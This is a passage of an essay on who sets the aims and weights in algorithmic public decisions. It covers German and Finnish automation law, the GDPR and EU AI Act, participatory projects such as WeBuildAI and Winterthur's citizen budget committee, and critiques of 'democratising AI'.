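The objections from legitimacy and agency apply mainly to the aims and the weights. Suppose the city has $1 million left. Spending it on the clinic would cut the wait by a week, while spending it on the park would put 2,000 more residents within a short walk of green space. The park is the better choice only if those residents' access matters more than a week's wait, which neither the software nor the city can determine from data. But residents can argue about a comparison like this at a hearing, and if they settle it together, they become joint authors of the budget's priorities.

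Once citizens have chosen how to weigh competing claims, having a computer do the calculation takes little control away from anyone, provided the software applies the weights they chose. It can even support belonging, since a rule that treats everyone alike spares people from having to please an official. But a model that learns from past decisions sets its own weights, so using it to do the calculation also hands over a political choice. The Dutch fraud model, for example, treated foreign nationality as a sign of error.

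Exceptions matter most to people whose circumstances the rule's designers didn't foresee. A patient who missed three appointments while in hospital has a legitimate claim to an explanation that addresses their case, and to a hearing from someone who can change the decision. Belonging also matters when choosing aims, because if residents' separate valuations can't capture the worth of something like a minority language, the budget has to include it as a common aim.

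The steps are easier to separate for clinic appointments than for the budget. The clinic handles thousands of similar cases, so the city can settle a rule in advance and let software apply it. The budget is a single case each year. Councillors could try different weights until the system produced the budget they already wanted, then present those weights as a matter of principle. Fixing the weights first would prevent this, but residents would then be choosing numbers without knowing what they led to. A reasonable compromise is to let the council experiment but have it publish every version it tries. The council could handle exceptions by amending the draft, as it did when it came up with the smaller park.

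### Where the law draws the line

German and Finnish law mostly limit full automation to applying rules. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017 (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), a machine alone may make a binding official decision in a particular case only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, for example by saying that it "may" waive a fee. It has a margin of assessment when it makes the final judgment on whether an open term, such as "suitable", fits the case.

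The German broadcasting fee is suited to automation because households generally owe the same amount whatever they watch, which leaves little to judge. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a provision on the fee, lets regional broadcasters issue notices automatically, but only if no discretion or margin of assessment is involved.

Finland's rules, in force since 1 May 2023, allow automation only when a case doesn't need individual consideration. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) explains them in a decision to automate some of the official statements that unemployment benefits depend on. A computer may decide a case if the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts, or if the law leaves a lot of room for interpretation but the authority always decides that type of case in the same way. For example, an office that has always accepted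 a hospital stay as a good excuse for a late form could write that practice into a rule. Germany's Section 35a seems to forbid this wherever the law gives the office discretion, though some German legal scholars argue for an approach closer to Finland's.

Finnish law requires people to write the rules for automated decisions in advance, which excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. Traficom, the transport agency, doesn't use learning AI for automated decisions, and Finnish Customs doesn't automate penalties. When jobseekers are given the chance to comment, any statement they submit goes to an official. The authority must tell people that a computer decided their case, and for at least five years it must be able to show which rules it used. People must also be able to have the authority reconsider a decision, unless it grants what they asked for.

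These safeguards protect people from a wrong result, but give them little control over the rule. One of KEHA Centre's directors approved its decision to automate, and nobody can appeal against that decision. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki studied the statements that organisations and others submitted while Finland was drafting the legislation. According to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, they found that the reforms overlook ordinary citizens and turn them into quality controllers. Robodebt showed how poorly it can work to make people find the government's mistakes themselves.

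The rules also leave a gap when a person is only nominally in charge. PRH, the Finnish registry office, explains that the law doesn't count it as automated decision-making when its system drafts a decision for an officer to handle. An officer who has time to read the draft is a safeguard, but if the officer approves every draft, the applicant may get neither human judgement nor the protections for automated decisions.

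Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, but national law can permit them if it includes safeguards, such as the right to human intervention. KEHA Centre considers that the right to challenge a decision satisfies this requirement, so a human might not review a case until after the computer has decided it.

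The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems according to how much harm they could do. Its *Annex III* classes AI as high-risk if authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. According to *Recital 58*, this is because people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities. AI that assigns pupils to schools is also classed as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements such as human oversight.

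These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes as high-risk, for example, a system that ranks elderly people for a limited number of home-care hours. The same applies to a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, even if an official makes the decision. The Act therefore covers automated drafts, which Finnish law leaves out. A system that only identifies people who might need preventive care is outside this category if nobody uses its output to limit or prioritise access. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the guidelines behind these examples as a draft on which the Commission was still consulting.

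The Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, and perhaps not Australia's aged-care tool either, although both did the kind of work it treats as high-risk. Most of these laws also don't cover the city's budget, because they protect individuals from decisions about themselves, and a decision to build a smaller park isn't about anyone in particular. Citizens therefore can't rely on these laws for a say in a computed budget.

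### Letting people build the rule

Some projects have let the people affected design the rule themselves. One is the food-donation project mentioned earlier, in which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019, *WeBuildAI*) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, an American non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that need it. Each donation raises a conflict between efficiency and equity, because a nearby food bank might already have plenty while one twelve miles away has had nothing for weeks.

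Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built models of their views on how much different factors should count, and these models voted on each donation. Staff received the results as recommendations with explanations, then made the decisions themselves. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it and considered it fair. Building the models also revealed that the organisation's managers had made inconsistent decisions.

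The test on past donations can't show how the algorithm would handle new problems, such as a charity that changes its behaviour to get more food. The people who ate the food were represented only by the organisations that served them, if at all. Lee and colleagues also found that how a model is built may influence the views it records, so whoever designs the questions keeps some power over the answers. Still, this is a more modest use of AI proxies than letting them vote on everything, because people thought about one recurring decision, checked that the model represented them, and left the final choice to staff.

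Good intentions can't replace this kind of involvement. Lee and colleagues describe software for setting school start times in Boston that officials and developers designed to reduce racial disparities. It overlooked other things that mattered to families and schools, and after they objected, the city didn't adopt it.

In *Komitee Equal Shares*, Yang and Scheurer (2025) went further by involving residents in almost every step of dividing up a budget. Each year, a foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, invites around 40 residents chosen by lot to distribute roughly 400,000 Swiss francs among cultural projects. In 2025, 38 residents considered 121 proposals. They first agreed on eight "impact fields", or effects they wanted the money to have, such as inclusion or support for newcomers. They voted online on how much each field should count, discussed the proposals in two rounds of small groups,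 and then distributed points individually.

An extended version of equal shares combined the results. It gave virtual money both to each resident and to the group responsible for each impact field. A resident could spend points on a favourite choir and also help a group judge what would be good for newcomers. Yang and Scheurer separated these roles because people who vote on public money often aren't sure whether to express their own taste or judge on everyone's behalf. Separating them answers part of the complaint that aggregation treats voting like shopping.

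The committee gave 378,901 francs to 43 projects, an average of about 8,800 each. Every funded project had a "voting receipt" that showed how much of its cost individual residents and the impact fields had each covered. For a project costing 9,000 francs, the receipt might show 6,000 from residents' own votes and 3,000 from the groups. Disappointed applicants could use these receipts to see where the money had gone, though the receipts don't show why a group preferred another project.

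The money came from a private foundation, not taxes, and few people's welfare depended on the result. The method also requires several sessions from each participant and involves very few people. The 38 members could reasonably say they decided the allocation, but Winterthur's other residents had about as much say as if officials had decided it.

### A decision that goes against you

People who didn't help design a rule may still accept its results more readily if they understand why others wanted something different. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 Americans on an online research platform. The participants voted on whether to set a minimum wage of $30 an hour, use race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and give domestic applicants strong priority over foreign ones. They all then learned that the decision had gone against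 them, regardless of how they had voted.

The experiment varied two things. About half the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. They had to look at three people with different views, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. Those who didn't see the display went straight from the vote to the decision.

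Among people who hadn't done the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. That would put the average viewer's trust above that of roughly three-quarters of the people who didn't see it. Viewers' understanding of how the group had reached the decision rose by 0.77 standard deviations. Their willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34, though this could be due to chance. They also had more respect for people who disagreed with them, but their support for the policies hardly changed. If the same happened in the city, the parents might accept the smaller park while still wanting the bigger one.

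The display didn't reliably make people more curious about others or more willing to engage with them. Hearing opposing views made some people more aware of how much they disagreed. One participant doubted that a conversation would end well for either side. If belonging requires people to want to engage with one another, this limits how much the method can contribute to it.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it also reduced the display's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had talked about their lives felt more invested and took the defeat harder. A city that invites residents to tell their stories could therefore raise their expectations and then disappoint them with its decision.

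The comparison group saw almost no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the recordings did better than a simple list of votes and reasons would have. No real policy depended on the result, and nobody in the study won. More troublingly, the researchers had fixed every outcome in advance and selected the profiles to match it. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while opponents saw a crowd in favour. One participant without the display suspected that the process was "rigged", and in a sense it was. The people who saw the display trusted the process more even though their votes had made no difference, so a city could use the same tool to explain an honest decision or to make a dishonest one look fair.

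### Is broad participation worth the trouble?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to the idea:

- AI doesn't create the kind of power that would need this form of legitimation.
- Broad participation duplicates institutions that already govern AI.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
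- It is morally short-sighted, and can overlook some problems and create others.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains the first objection in more detail. Himmelreich argues that the burdens of participation need a justification, such as coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives. On this view, AI is coercive only where it serves institutions that already coerce people, such as courts, and any pervasive effects come from the surrounding society. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that technology and society can't be separated so neatly. People in modern societies can't opt out of AI that banks, hospitals and courts rely on, and which definition of fairness its designers choose can affect whole groups.

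This reply stretches the meaning of coercion, but a public budget is coercive in the ordinary sense, because residents have to pay for the city's spending. Himmelreich's second objection is stronger here. If an elected council can set the aims, question the system's operators and change the result, a separate citizens' panel on the algorithm may add little. Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which would fit most of the cases in Australia better than a citizens' panel. Robodebt's victims, for example, needed a department that obeyed the law and changed its calculation after losing at a tribunal.

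Supporters of participation can also limit what they ask of people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that residents should have power over a system's objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts set the technical parameters within those limits. It proposes spending more on participation where the risks are greater, and comparing the cost with that of a harmful system. Robodebt's settlements alone came to almost $1.7 billion, enough to fund many public meetings, but such meetings would have saved that money only if they had changed the scheme.

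It also accepts that organised interests can capture participation and that local discussions can exclude people. A panel on the city's algorithm might attract software consultants and parents who have a babysitter, just as the hearing did. Choosing members by lot and paying them for their time would help but add to the cost that worries Himmelreich.

### Consulting people after the decision

Participation can also do harm by lending approval to decisions officials have already made. Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation" to distinguish real influence from the appearance of it. On the lowest rungs, authorities educate or manipulate people into supporting a plan. On the middle rungs, they consult people but need not act on what they hear, which Arnstein calls tokenism. Citizens share or control the decision only on the top rungs. Critics of technology companies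 call it "participation-washing" when consultations make a project look democratic while its owners keep the power and the benefits.

Consultations on public algorithms have often reached only the middle of the ladder of citizen participation. Ofqual consulted the public on its grading model but didn't publish the details until results day. Lynda Henderson's part in designing Australia's aged-care tool made it look more legitimate but gave her no power over how the government used it.

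Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that people need the option of refusing a system altogether, which consultations on its design often leave out. The city would therefore have to ask residents before it signed a contract, and include the council's usual way of setting the budget among the choices. If residents accepted the system, they would still need a real chance to revoke it later, since their authorship depends on that. The council could write every fourth budget without the software, so that its staff kept the necessary skills and residents had a recent budget to compare with the system's when they decided whether to keep it.
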